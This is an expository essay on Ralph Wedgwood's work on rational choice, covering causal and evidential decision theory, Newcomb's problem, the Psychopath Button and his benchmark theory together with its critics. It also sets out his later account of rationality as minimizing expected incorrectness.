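# Ralph Wedgwood's The Value of Rationality and its account of rational choice

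## Before 2011: rational choice and the cases that divide its theories

Ralph Wedgwood is a philosopher at the University of Southern California who writes on ethics, the theory of knowledge and rationality. He taught at MIT from 1995 and at Oxford from 2002, and moved to California in 2012, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2024). In his book *The Value of Rationality* (2017), he argues that rational thinking consists in coherence among a person's mental states, such as beliefs, experiences, preferences and intentions. He holds that this coherence matters because it has a built-in probabilistic connection with getting things right. Getting things right means believing what is true and choosing something both good and feasible.

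The book is about rationality in general, and Wedgwood meant to treat choice at length elsewhere. Ali Hasan, in a review of *The Value of Rationality*, describes it as the first part of a trilogy, with *The Rationality of Belief* and *The Rationality of Choice* to follow. The second part came out in 2023 as *Rationality and Belief*. The third has not appeared. USC Dornsife's *Publications List* (2023), a page on Wedgwood's university site that was current in April 2026, lists three books by him, none of them on choice. Readers therefore have to work out what his view implies for choice under uncertainty from the 2017 book and several papers. In one of these, *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem* (published online in 2011 and in print in 2013), he proposes a new rule of choice, benchmark theory, because he thinks that the established rules each fail on one of two puzzles.

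### Probability and expected value

People usually have to choose without knowing everything that bears on the choice. Suppose Ana is leaving for work and has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Her *credence* in rain, meaning her degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.3. Decision theorists treat credences as probabilities, so her credence in a dry day is 0.7. Rain and dry weather are *states of nature*, meaning ways the world may be that Ana is certain her choice cannot affect. The numbers in the table measure how good each outcome would be.

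| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | 6 | 8 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 |

We find an option's *expected value* by multiplying its value in each state by the probability of that state and adding up the results. Carrying the umbrella has an expected value of 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4. Leaving it has an expected value of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7. Ana should carry it, since its expected value is slightly higher.

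Suppose now that Ana half-hears the forecast every morning and never remembers it, but knows that she tends to reach for the umbrella on days when the forecast was bad. Her own choice is therefore evidence about the weather. Her credence in rain is 0.6 on the assumption that she carries the umbrella, and 0.1 on the assumption that she leaves it. These *conditional probabilities* fit with her overall credence of 0.3 if her credence that she will carry the umbrella is 0.4 (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3). Using them reverses the ranking: carrying comes to 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.8, and leaving to 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. But although leaving the umbrella at home would be evidence of dry weather, it would have no effect on whether it rains.

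The two calculations belong to two rival theories. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the rule of choosing the option with the highest expected value, using the plain, unconditional probabilities of the states of nature. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the rule of choosing the option with the highest expected value, using for each option the probabilities conditional on choosing it. If P(S) is the probability of a state S, P(S | A) its probability on the assumption that one chooses option A, and v(A, S) the value of A in that state, then the two scores for A are:

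- CDT: the sum, over all states, of P(S) × v(A, S)
- EDT: the sum, over all states, of P(S | A) × v(A, S)

Wedgwood also notes that CDT requires the possibilities in the sum to be states of nature, beyond the agent's control, while an evidential decision theorist may divide up the possibilities in any way, as long as exactly one of them must be true. Some theorists construct the values from the agent's preferences and others take them to measure how good the options really are, but the puzzles arise either way.

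Which theory one uses usually makes no difference, because most choices are not evidence about the states of nature. When P(S | A) equals P(S) for every option, the two sums are the same.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the best-known case of conflict in 1969. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices, whom Wedgwood calls Alice, presents you with a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. Alice has already predicted your choice and set up the boxes. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that one, and left it empty if she expected you to take both.

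| | $1,000,000 in the opaque box | Nothing in the opaque box |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An evidential decision theorist calculates the expected value of each choice on the supposition that you make it. Assuming that value is proportional to money, if you take only the opaque box, Alice has almost certainly foreseen it, so the probability of the million is practically 1 and the expected value is about $1,000,000. If you take both boxes, Alice has almost certainly foreseen that too, so the opaque box is almost certainly empty and the expected value is about $1,000. EDT therefore favours taking only the opaque box.

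Taking one box is better under EDT even if Alice predicts only slightly better than chance. If she is right with probability r whichever choice you make, taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000 × r, and taking both has an expected value of $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × r. The first is higher when r is greater than 0.5005.

The causal calculation starts from the fact that the money is already either in the box or not. If p is your unconditional credence that it is there, taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000 × p. Taking both has an expected value of $1,001,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which simplifies to $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. This is $1,000 more for every value of p, so CDT favours taking both boxes. Taking one box is strictly *dominated*, because taking both is better in every state of nature.

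Philosophers remain divided. One-boxers point out that people who take one box tend to leave with a million dollars, while people who take two tend to leave with a thousand. Two-boxers answer that those who got rich were lucky to face boxes containing a million dollars, and that each could have taken another $1,000. Wedgwood is a two-boxer who thinks it is foolish to pass up the extra money. He endorses the philosopher David Lewis's 1981 complaint that EDT amounts to "an irrational policy of massaging the news", since people who take one box are acting to receive good news about a state they can do nothing to bring about.

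### The Psychopath Button

In 2007 Andy Egan published a group of counterexamples to CDT, the theory that someone who agrees with Wedgwood about the boxes might expect to settle on. Wedgwood discusses the Psychopath Button most. You can press a button that will kill every psychopath. You would like a world without psychopaths, unless you are one yourself, in which case you would much rather stay alive. You are virtually certain that only a psychopath would press the button, and convinced that not pressing would show that you are not one.

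| | You are a psychopath | You are not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | +10 |
| Do not press | 0 | 0 |

Let p now be your credence that you are a psychopath. Under CDT, pressing has an expected value of −90 × p + 10 × (1 − p), or 10 − 100 × p, and not pressing has an expected value of 0. CDT therefore recommends pressing whenever p is below 0.1. If p is 0.05, for instance, pressing has an expected value of 5.

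You can think yourself very unlikely to be a psychopath and also be sure that you are one if you press, as long as you doubt that you will press. If all pressers are psychopaths and all who refrain are not, your credence that you are a psychopath equals your credence that you will press. So pressing comes out best under CDT exactly for those people who are confident that they won't do it. Suppose one of them follows the calculation and decides to press. Her credence that she is a psychopath then rises towards 1, the score for pressing falls towards −90, and CDT now favours not pressing.

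Pressing seems irrational to many philosophers, including Egan and Wedgwood. A person who presses ought to be certain, as she does it, that she is killing herself. EDT fits this judgement, since the expected value conditional on pressing is about −90, compared with 0 for refraining. But if two-boxers are right, EDT gives the wrong answer about the boxes. So neither EDT nor CDT fits both of Wedgwood's judgements. He wanted benchmark theory to fit both, by giving the same answer as CDT about the boxes and a different one about the button.

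Philosophers dispute how much the button case counts against CDT. A defender of CDT could object that the case is impossible. Wedgwood follows Egan in replying that it requires only a high conditional credence, and it is hard to see why nobody could rationally have one. A defender could also try to explain the judgement away, perhaps by adapting the "tickle defence" that Ellery Eells discussed in 1982, which holds that an agent who already knows her own desires learns nothing more about herself from the choice they lead to. Wedgwood believes that this would fail too, but he does not argue the point.

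Others have defended CDT since. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if the familiar Newcomb cases do not refute CDT, Egan's cases do not either. Bales (2018), in *Intentions and instability*, argues that Egan's objection fails if we choose between intentions rather than acts. Solomon, in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, suggests that attention to risk aversion might make the case somewhat less troubling for CDT. On that view, pressing looks so bad partly because we fear a large loss, which is an old problem for expected value theories of any kind. The counterexample relies on the intuition against pressing, so it gives a reader who is content to press the button no reason to give up CDT.

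### Ratifiability

In 1983 Richard Jeffrey, the leading exponent of EDT, proposed to repair the theory by requiring a rational choice to be *ratifiable*, meaning that it must still look best on the assumption that you choose it. To test an option, you suppose that you choose it and score every option using the probabilities you would then have. The option passes if no alternative scores higher.

The extra condition deals with Newcomb's problem rather well. If you take only the opaque box, the million is almost certainly there, and taking both boxes would have brought $1,001,000, so one-boxing fails the condition. If you take both, the opaque box is almost certainly empty, and taking it alone would have brought nothing, so two-boxing passes. An evidential decision theorist who adopts the condition can therefore recommend taking both boxes.

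The button case is different. The table gives the expected value of each option on each supposition, with the conditional probabilities rounded to 1 and 0.

| | Score for pressing | Score for not pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Supposing that you press | −90 | 0 |
| Supposing that you do not press | +10 | 0 |

Whether you suppose that you press or that you don't, the other option looks better. Neither option is ratifiable, so if a rational choice must be ratifiable, you have no rational choice.

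Wedgwood allows that there may be situations like that. His example is Death in Damascus, a case that Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1978, in which a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and his choice of either city is strong evidence that Death is waiting for him there. His options are equally bad, and it is at least arguable that nothing he does will be rational. In the button case, the options are not equally bad. A person who presses expects to lose 90, while a person who refrains expects to miss out on 10, and Wedgwood takes it to be clear that refraining is rational. The ratifiability test doesn't reflect this difference, because it depends only on whether some alternative looks better, not on how much better.

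### The right choice and the rational choice

Wedgwood came to these puzzles with a view about what rational choice is for, which he had set out in a 2003 paper, "Choosing Rationally and Choosing Correctly". The paper takes up a dispute between *constructivists* and defenders of the *recognitional* view. Patrick Yarnell explains the two positions in a review of *Weakness of Will and Practical Irrationality*, the volume that contains the paper. Constructivists hold that there are truths about what it is good to do because there are rational procedures for making choices. On the recognitional view, those truths explain why there are rational procedures.

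Wedgwood defends the recognitional view against an obvious challenge. Given any substantive account of a good thing to do, such as that it is the act that brings the most pleasure, a sane and intelligent person can still ask why she should always choose what is good in that way. According to Yarnell, Wedgwood answers with a formal, abstract version of the view and then raises the same challenge against the constructivists.

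If the truths come first, there are two ways to assess a choice. Whether it is *correct*, Wedgwood's word for getting things right, depends on how the world is, and whether it is rational depends on what is in the chooser's mind. Hasan reports an example from the 2017 book, where Wedgwood extends the distinction to thinking in general. Someone in a maze rationally but falsely believes that she ought to turn right to get out. Suppose she is relying on a map she has every reason to trust, and the exit is in fact on the left. In one sense of "ought" she ought to turn left, because that is the way out, but in another sense, relative to her own perspective, she ought to turn right. Turning right is therefore rational but incorrect. A companion with the same map who turns left on a whim makes the correct choice irrationally.

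For Wedgwood, the objectively right choice is one that is at least as good as any alternative in the actual state of nature, and people need probabilities only because they don't know which choice that is. But in Newcomb's problem you do know that taking both boxes is objectively right, because it is the better choice whether or not the million is there.

In the button case, the right choice is to press if you are not a psychopath and to refrain if you are. But pressing is nearly conclusive evidence that you are a psychopath, and refraining that you are not, so whichever you choose, you can be almost certain that you are choosing incorrectly. The person in the maze expects her turn to be the right one, whereas here you can only choose the size of your likely mistake, which is 90 if you press and 10 if you refrain.

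## 2011 to 2015: benchmark theory and its critics

Benchmark theory starts from the idea that we should compare each option only with the alternatives available in the same circumstances. Wedgwood takes this from a scene in *The Lord of the Rings*. Frodo wishes that the evil he faces had not arisen in his lifetime, and the wizard Gandalf answers that people in such times can choose only "what to do with the time that is given us". Wedgwood reads Gandalf's "time" as the actual state of nature. No option can change which state we are in, so wishing for a pleasant state rather than a nasty one, though natural, doesn't help us choose. All that matters is which options are better than others in the actual state.

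Usually we don't know which state we are in, so we have to weigh several. Wedgwood proposes that we should then consider only the differences between options within each state. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential decision theorist compares the $1,000,000 that one-boxers get in one state with the $1,000 that two-boxers get in the other. On Gandalf's principle, only the differences within each state are relevant, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing whether or not the million is there.

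CDT already fits the principle. Suppose dry days became better for Ana by 5 points, whether or not she carried her umbrella. If her credence in a dry day is 0.7, both options would gain 3.5 points under CDT, so their ranking would stay the same. Under EDT, leaving the umbrella would gain 4.5 points and carrying it only 2, because leaving it is better evidence of a dry day. Wedgwood wants to keep this feature of CDT while using EDT's conditional probabilities, which he thinks the button case requires.

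### The rule

With two options, the *benchmark* for a state is the midpoint of their values in that state. An option's *comparative value* is its own value minus the benchmark. If b(S) is the benchmark for state S, the score for option A is:

- Benchmark theory: the sum, over all states, of P(S | A) × (v(A, S) − b(S))

A rational choice is one with the highest score. For Ana, the benchmark is 3 in rain and 9 on a dry day. Relative to these benchmarks, carrying the umbrella is worth +3 in rain and −1 on a dry day, and leaving it behind is worth −3 and +1. With her conditional probabilities, carrying scores 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.4, and leaving scores −0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is therefore the rational choice, as it is under CDT.

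In Newcomb's problem, the benchmark is $1,000,500 if the million is in the opaque box and $500 if it isn't. In both states, one-boxing yields $500 less than the benchmark and two-boxing yields $500 more, so their scores are −500 and +500 however good Alice is at predicting.

The button case has different benchmarks, −45 if you are a psychopath and +5 if you are not.

| | Comparative value if you are a psychopath | Comparative value if you are not | Score |
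|---|---|---|---|
| Press | −45 | +5 | −45 |
| Do not press | +45 | −5 | −5 |

Pressing makes it practically certain that you are a psychopath, so its score is −45. Refraining makes it practically certain that you are not, so its score is −5, and you should refrain. (In a draft of the paper, Wedgwood changes the −90 to −100 partway through, which makes the score for pressing −50. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who discusses the published version in the blog post *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*, has −90 and −45.)

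Both verdicts follow from how the rule compares two options, A and B. The difference between their scores is the sum, over all states S, of the average of P(S | A) and P(S | B), multiplied by v(A, S) − v(B, S). CDT would give the same difference for someone who thought herself equally likely to choose either option. Benchmark theory therefore agrees with CDT whenever the choice is no evidence about the states, and it never favours a dominated option when there are only two. But your confidence that you won't press the button no longer counts in favour of pressing it, because the rule in effect sets everyone's credence that they are a psychopath at one half.

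### Why the midpoint?

The benchmark could instead be the best value available in each state, in which case an option's score measures its expected *regret*, or how far it falls short of the best. If the benchmark is the worst value, the score measures what Wedgwood calls *relief*, or how far the option exceeds the worst. He rejects both benchmarks because each ignores something that seems to matter.

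Relief fails in the button case because it gives both choices 0. Either choice is almost certainly the wrong one, but one mistake is nine times as large as the other.

Expected regret has the opposite fault. Suppose that A yields 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, while B yields 0 in the first and 100 in the second. If you choose A, you are certain to be in the first state, and if you choose B, you are certain to be in the second. Either way, you will have chosen the better option for your state, so both options have an expected regret of 0, even though A would be better than its alternative by only 1 and B by 100.

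| Benchmark | Press | Do not press | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best value (regret) | −90 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst value (relief) | 0 | 0 | +1 | +100 |
| Midpoint | −45 | −5 | +0.5 | +50 |

Using the midpoint as the benchmark credits an option for beating the alternative and penalizes it for losing. Wedgwood notes that this is equivalent to a measure the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, which takes the difference between the two options. He keeps the benchmark because he needs it for choices among more than two options.

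### Objections with two options

Some people will reject Gandalf's principle once they see what it implies. In one of Wedgwood's examples, Alice has filled two boxes, Left and Right, and you must take exactly one. If she predicted Left, she put $100 in Left and $120 in Right. If she predicted Right, she put $1,000 in Left and $500 in Right. A person who takes Left will almost certainly get $100, and a person who takes Right will almost certainly get $500. Benchmark theory nevertheless favours Left, scoring it −10 against −250 for Right, because someone who takes Left misses out on only $20 and someone who takes Right misses out on $500. Wedgwood finds this acceptable and thinks that taking Right would be another way of massaging the news. He reports that many of the philosophers he asked disagreed.

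Schwarz changes the button case so that killing the psychopaths is worth +100 to you, rather than +10, if you are not one of them. Pressing still scores −45, but refraining now scores −50, so on Wedgwood's theory you should press. Yet you can still be practically certain, as you press, that you are killing yourself. If that is why pressing seemed irrational, a larger reward in a state you are almost sure you are not in should make no difference. Wedgwood could answer that someone who refrains now gives up more than a presser loses. This is true, but it isn't why most people find pressing irrational, and the button case was his main evidence against CDT. Schwarz doesn't rely on the case in this way, since he thinks that CDT handles the original correctly.

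Robert Bassett published a different kind of counterexample in 2015. Abelard Podgorski's *Tournament Decision Theory* gives a case with the same structure, in which a predictor offers you box A or box B. If she predicted you would take A, she put $10,000 in A and nothing in B. If she predicted you would take B, she put $1,000 in B and nothing in A, and also paid $1,000,000 into your bank account yesterday.

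| | She predicted A | She predicted B |
|---|---|---|
| Take box A | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Take box B | $0 | $1,001,000 |

Box A scores +5,000 and box B scores +500, so benchmark theory requires you to take A. EDT favours B, because taking it is evidence that the million is there. CDT's recommendation depends on which choice you think she predicted. Bassett thinks both choices are rational.

Bassett's case poses a problem for Wedgwood's argument against the regret benchmark, because Wedgwood's example has the same structure. In both cases, each option is the best one in the state it indicates. In Wedgwood's example, B wins by the larger margin, but it also leaves you better off, with 100 rather than 1. So we might prefer B because we are comparing how pleasant the two states are, which Gandalf's principle forbids. Bassett's case separates the two considerations, and the preference for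 the larger margin then looks much less secure. The regret benchmark gives a tie there, as Bassett thinks it should.

Podgorski defends the verdict for A. He sees no reason to insist on B except a wish for good news about things outside one's control. In *The causal decision theorist's guide to managing the news*, Gallow distinguishes news that the world is good from news that an act can make the world better, and thinks that only the second kind counts in the act's favour. Taking B indicates that you are rich, but taking A indicates that your choice is worth $10,000. This is a reasonable case for preferring A, but it doesn't prove that taking B is irrational. Podgorski mentions that one could allow both options by comparing margins only when neither is ratifiable.

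### Three or more options

Wedgwood saw that the obvious way to extend the theory, making the benchmark the average value of all the available options, would not work as it stands. The available options always include some that nobody considers, such as giving all your money to the politician you most despise or committing a crime in a way that guarantees your arrest. Including them lowers the average, often by more in some states than in others.

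To show how this can affect the button case, Schwarz adds a third option, X, which is terrible in both states and provides no evidence about which state you are in.

| | You are a psychopath | You are not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | +10 |
| Do not press | 0 | 0 |
| X | −210 | −10 |
| Benchmark (average) | −100 | 0 |

Pressing now scores +10 and refraining scores 0, so the theory favours pressing. Adding X lowers the benchmark by 55 if you are a psychopath and by only 5 if you are not. This raises the score for pressing more, because pressing indicates that you are a psychopath. Podgorski produces a similar reversal by adding a dominated third city to a version of Death in Damascus.

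Wedgwood's repair is to calculate the average only over options that deserve to be taken seriously. He excludes options that you are virtually certain you will never choose and options that some alternative dominates, even weakly. An option is weakly dominated if an alternative is better in one state and at least as good in the others. X is worse than both pressing and refraining in each state, so it is excluded. The benchmarks then return to −45 and +5, and you should refrain.

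In the draft he also sketches a more complicated procedure. After the same exclusions, you take the average of every subset of the remaining options as a benchmark, and discard any option that is suboptimal on all of these benchmarks. You repeat this until no more options are eliminated, and may then choose any that remain. But a subset can contain a single option, so the value of pressing or the value of refraining can itself be the benchmark in each state. On the first benchmark, pressing scores 0 and refraining scores −10, and on the second, pressing scores −90 and refraining scores 0. Neither option is suboptimal on every benchmark, so this procedure permits pressing the button, and the simpler repair is therefore better for Wedgwood's purposes.

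Schwarz objects to both of its exclusions, which remove options the agent is certain she will avoid and options that are dominated. The first doesn't apply if we stipulate that the agent is not certain she will avoid the option. If Wedgwood replied that people are always certain they won't choose irrationally, the exclusion would remove every irrational option before the theory compared any. The second exclusion removes one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, which is dominated but which many philosophers think rational. A theory should explain why they are wrong, and it can't do so by comparing the options if only two-boxing is left. Wedgwood does not apply this exclusion when he works through the problem.

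Wedgwood excludes dominated options because, when only two options are compared, a dominated option always ranks below the one that dominates it, wherever the benchmark lies, as long as every state has some probability. Schwarz replies with a case in which the theory without this exclusion ranks a dominated option first. You can press a red button, a green button or neither. Your twin faces the same choice in another room, and you are confident that your twin will choose as you do. The table gives your winnings.

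| | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press red | $5 | $30 | $200 |
| Press green | $55 | $0 | $40 |
| Press neither | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Benchmark (average) | $40 | $30 | $100 |

Since your twin will almost certainly do as you do, red scores 5 − 40 = −35, green scores 0 − 30 = −30, and pressing neither button scores 60 − 100 = −40. Green has the highest score. But pressing neither button always pays $60, while green always pays less, and you can expect it to pay nothing.

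The repair excludes green because pressing neither button dominates it. This avoids the absurd recommendation, but Schwarz asks what entitles Wedgwood to discard an option that his own principles would rank first. The repaired theory's advice is still hard to accept, because it favours red, which will almost certainly pay $5, over a guaranteed $60. The benchmark is now $32.50 if your twin presses red and $130 if your twin presses neither, so pressing red scores −27.5 and pressing neither scores −70. A defender could reply that you will almost certainly miss out on $140 if you press neither, but only $55 if you press red. The same reasoning favoured the Left box, and anyone who was unconvinced by it there will find it even less convincing here.

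Dominance isn't even necessary for trouble. Schwarz changes the winnings as follows.

| | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press red | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Press green | $0 | $10 | −$40 |
| Press neither | $5 | $5 | $0 |
| Benchmark (average) | $5 | $5 | −$10 |

Red and green each score +5 and pressing neither scores +10, so benchmark theory recommends pressing neither. That choice will almost certainly pay nothing, while pressing either button would almost certainly pay $10. No option dominates any other, so we cannot exclude any for being dominated. Pressing neither scores well only because green would be so bad if your twin pressed neither. Red would be better than neither in that same state, but this doesn't change the recommendation.

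Bassett argues that Wedgwood gives no good reason for excluding weakly dominated options, and that excluding them threatens to conflict with traditional game theory. Suppose two players each pick A or B, and each gets $1 if both pick A and nothing otherwise. B is weakly dominated, but both picking B is a Nash equilibrium, since neither player could gain by switching alone. A player who is certain that the other will pick B loses nothing by picking it too. Bassett's objection has less force against a rule that excludes only strictly dominated options, which are worse than some alternative whatever happens, and that rule would still deal with X and with green.

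### Options as voters

Rachael Briggs named benchmark theory in *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* (2010), after reading Wedgwood's work before publication. In his draft, Wedgwood used only the term "evidentially expected comparative value", but he adopted Briggs's name in the abstract he published in *Synthese* in 2011.

Schwarz reports that Briggs found a way round the exclusion of dominated options. The button case is given a third state, with negligible probability, in which X is slightly better than the other two options. X is then no longer dominated, so it is included in the average again, and pressing again ranks first. But a possibility that is almost certain not to arise should not decide whether someone presses the button. Wedgwood could also exclude options that are nearly dominated, but he would then need to specify how close to dominated an option must be.

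Briggs's main argument is more general and rests on treating decision rules as voting rules. The voters are the people you might become by choosing each option, and the candidates are the options. Each voter ranks the options by how good they look given what you would believe after making that voter's choice. In the first twin case, the voter who has pressed red expects the twin to have pressed red too, so this voter ranks pressing neither first, pressing green second and pressing red last.

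Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can satisfy a short list of attractive conditions. Briggs argues that decision rules face a similar limit, so EDT, CDT, benchmark theory and any replacement for them will all have counterexamples. But Briggs thinks most decisions resemble elections in which all the voters agree, and in those cases every plausible rule gives the same answer.

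Wedgwood replies that one of the conditions, the counterpart of the *Pareto principle*, has no place in a theory of choice. Under that principle, if every voter prefers one option to another, the rule should rank the preferred option higher. On his approach, an option counts only by how well it compares with its alternatives on the assumption that you choose it. He likens this to a deliberation won by the candidates who argue best for themselves, rather than an election won by whoever gets the most votes.

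The reply is consistent with the formula but hard to reconcile with the repair. All three voters in the first twin case prefer pressing neither to pressing green, including the one who has pressed green. If unanimity doesn't matter, it is hard to see why green shouldn't win on its own score. Yet Wedgwood excludes green, as he does every dominated option, and the voters are bound to agree in cases of dominance (again, if every state has some probability). He therefore needs to explain why their agreement matters only when it rests on dominance. His remark that dominated options lose every two-way comparison is a start, but it concerns pairs of options, while the formula for three or more scores each option against an average.

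## 2017: rationality as the pursuit of correct choices

Benchmark theory gives a rule for identifying rational choices but does not explain why it matters whether a choice is rational. Wedgwood addresses that question for both beliefs and choices in *The Value of Rationality*. His central claim is that "rational" is a *normative* concept, meaning that rational thinking is in some way good and that in some sense we ought to think as rationality requires. Niko Kolodny had argued in 2005 that nobody can give a plausible reason for complying with the norms of rationality, and Benjamin Kiesewetter (2019), in *Review of The Value of Rationality by Ralph Wedgwood*, finds it natural to read the book as an answer to that challenge. Hasan describes the worry that rationality, if it is only coherence, might be no more than a "pretty pattern" in the mind.

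### Coherence in the mind, correctness in the world

Irrationality sometimes brings rewards. If an eccentric billionaire offered you a fortune for believing something absurd, it would seem good to believe it. *What is the value of rationality, and why does it matter?* (2017), an Oxford University Press blog post that summarizes the argument, argues that words like "good" and "should" change their meaning with the context. Earning the fortune would be good in one sense, but thinking rationally would still be good in another.

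Wedgwood holds that the rationality of your thinking depends only on what is in your mind at the time, a view called *internalism*. Giacomo Melis, in *How many normative notions of rationality?*, describes the kind of case that motivates this view. Two people have the same experiences and apparent memories and reason in the same way, but an evil demon deceives one of them about her surroundings. Wedgwood considers them equally rational, even though most of her beliefs are false and most of the other person's are true. Likewise, on his view, two people in Newcomb's problem who have the same thoughts and make the same choice are equally rational, even if only one of them faces a box with a million dollars in it.

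Wedgwood also classes rationality as a virtue, broadly like justice or courage. A virtue involves a good disposition, good performances that come from it, and a more abstract goodness in whatever the disposition would normally produce. Ana exercises the virtue if she carries her umbrella because she has weighed the chance of rain. If she takes it because a coin landed heads, she does what a rational person in her position would do, but only by luck.

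On Wedgwood's view, coherence matters because every attitude that can be rational aims at correctness, which lies outside the mind. Beliefs aim at truth, and Kiesewetter reports that, for Wedgwood, choices aim at a course of action that is both feasible and good. The external world cannot guide our thinking directly, so we have to pursue correctness using what is in our minds. The "aim" is partly a metaphor. Wedgwood means that irrational thinking is bad news, in terms of probability, about how correct that thinking is.

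### One formula for belief and choice

In chapter 9 he makes this link precise. A person's mental states at a given time fix a set of possible worlds and a probability distribution P over them. Her way of thinking is incorrect to some degree in each world, and we find its *expected incorrectness* by weighting those degrees by P and adding them up. If I(A, w) is the incorrectness of A in world w, the formula is:

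- Expected incorrectness of A: the sum, over all worlds w, of P(w) × I(A, w)

Wedgwood's slogan is that being rational means doing "as well as possible at minimizing expected incorrectness". The better a way of thinking does this compared with the available alternatives, the more rational it is.

In *Measuring Beliefs' Incorrectness*, Wedgwood argues for a quadratic measure of how incorrect a belief is. A credence of c has an incorrectness of (1 − c)² if the proposition is true and c² if it is false. Expected incorrectness is always lowest when the credence matches the probability. For example, if the probability of rain is 0.3, a credence of 0.3 has an expected incorrectness of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a credence of 0.5 and 0.3 for complete confidence in a dry day.

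We know when a choice is correct, but not how to measure how incorrect a bad one is. Suppose we measure this by how far the choice falls short of the best option in each state, which is the measure of regret that Wedgwood considered in 2011. This fits his view of the objectively right choice, which always has a shortfall of 0. Carrying the umbrella falls short by 2 on a dry day, and leaving it behind falls short by 6 in rain. If Ana's credence in rain is 0.3, carrying it has an expected incorrectness of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 and leaving it has 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, so she should carry it.

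Wedgwood put off much of the detail to the later volumes. Hasan describes the account of the worlds and their probabilities as a sketch that specifies no particular probability measure. Wedgwood has since explained in *Rationality and Belief* which probability function matters for beliefs. The missing volume on choice would have been the place to explain which one matters for choices.

### The button again

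The relation between this formula and benchmark theory therefore has to be inferred. Wedgwood does not make the following comparison, and its measure of shortfall is an assumption. In the Psychopath Button, pressing falls short by 90 if you are a psychopath, and refraining falls short by 10 if you are not.

| Probabilities used | Expected shortfall of pressing | Expected shortfall of not pressing | Better choice |
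|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed credence of 0.05 that you are a psychopath | 4.5 | 9.5 | Press |
| Conditional on each choice | 90 | 10 | Do not press |

With a fixed credence, the verdict is always the same as under CDT. An option's expected shortfall is the expected value of the best option in each state minus the expected value of the option itself. If the probabilities are fixed, the first quantity is the same for all options, so this benchmark cancels out when they are compared, as any other benchmark would. Here it is 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. Subtracting the CDT scores of 5 for pressing and 0 for refraining gives expected shortfalls of 4.5 and 9.5.

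With conditional probabilities, the expected value of the best option doesn't cancel, because it now depends on what you choose. If you press, you are almost certainly a psychopath, and the best you could have done is 0. If you refrain, you are almost certainly not one, and the best you could have done is 10. Subtracting the EDT scores of −90 for pressing and 0 for refraining gives 90 and 10.

In 2011, Wedgwood explained the cancellation by comparing CDT with utilitarianism, drawing on a point Amartya Sen made in 1973. In this comparison, each state is a group of people, and its probability is the size of the group. If no policy affects the size of any group, we can set the zero on each group's welfare scale anywhere, because moving it changes every policy's total by the same amount. But if policies affect the sizes, moving the zero can change which policy comes out best.

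The book's formula yields benchmark theory only if we use conditional probabilities and measure incorrectness from the midpoint. But then a correct choice would have negative incorrectness, and the further it beat the alternative, the more negative its incorrectness would be. In Bassett's case, taking box A would score −5,000 and taking box B −500, although either choice is almost certainly correct once you make it. The incorrectness of a belief, by contrast, can't fall below 0, which is the score for full confidence in a truth. A unified account of belief and choice therefore fits the regret benchmark better than the midpoint, even though Wedgwood rejected regret in 2011.

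Wedgwood's book does not clearly settle which probabilities to use. He compares all the alternatives using the same distribution P, which suggests fixed probabilities and hence CDT. But P depends on everything in the person's mind, and Wedgwood points out in a companion paper from the same year, *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, that a choice is itself a mental event. Hasan reports that truths about your current mental states have probability 1 under P. If these include your choice, P differs between a person who presses and a person who refrains. By her own P, the person who presses could have done better by 90, and the person who refrains could have done better by 10. Neither does as well as possible, just as neither option passes Jeffrey's ratifiability test. However, rationality comes in degrees in the book, and Melis reports that thinking counts as rational without qualification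 if it is no more irrational than any available alternative. Refraining could meet this standard, since it falls short by much less than pressing does.

### Why use conditional probabilities?

Wedgwood's 2011 argument for conditional probabilities starts from belief, using the proposition "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining", an example he owes to Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi. The proposition may well be true, and your evidence could make it almost certain. But if you believed it, you would believe that it is raining, so its second half would be false. Wedgwood thinks it would be irrational to believe it even for a split second, because it has a very low probability on the assumption that you believe it. Since the purpose of reasoning about what is the case is to *believe* the truth, he concludes that your belief in any proposition should depend on how probable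 the proposition is if you believe it.

He then makes the same point about choice. Some ways of acting would turn out wonderfully, but only if you had not chosen them. For instance, being spontaneous might charm your friends, but not if you had decided to be spontaneous. The right choice is one that will turn out well if you make it, so Wedgwood thinks we should judge an option by the probabilities conditional on choosing it.

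The examples don't quite support this conclusion. Believing the proposition about the rain makes it false, and deciding to be spontaneous makes the act less spontaneous. A causal decision theorist can accept both points, because the theory covers what a choice causes. Pressing the button, by contrast, is only evidence that the person is already a psychopath and does not make them one.

Wedgwood considers a rival explanation of the rain example, which uses the probability that the proposition *would* be true if you believed it. He objects that such probabilities may not form a consistent distribution, as Lewis showed in 1976, whereas a rational person's credences must. But CDT, as he defines it, uses ordinary credences in states of nature, which do form a consistent distribution, so the objection doesn't affect it.

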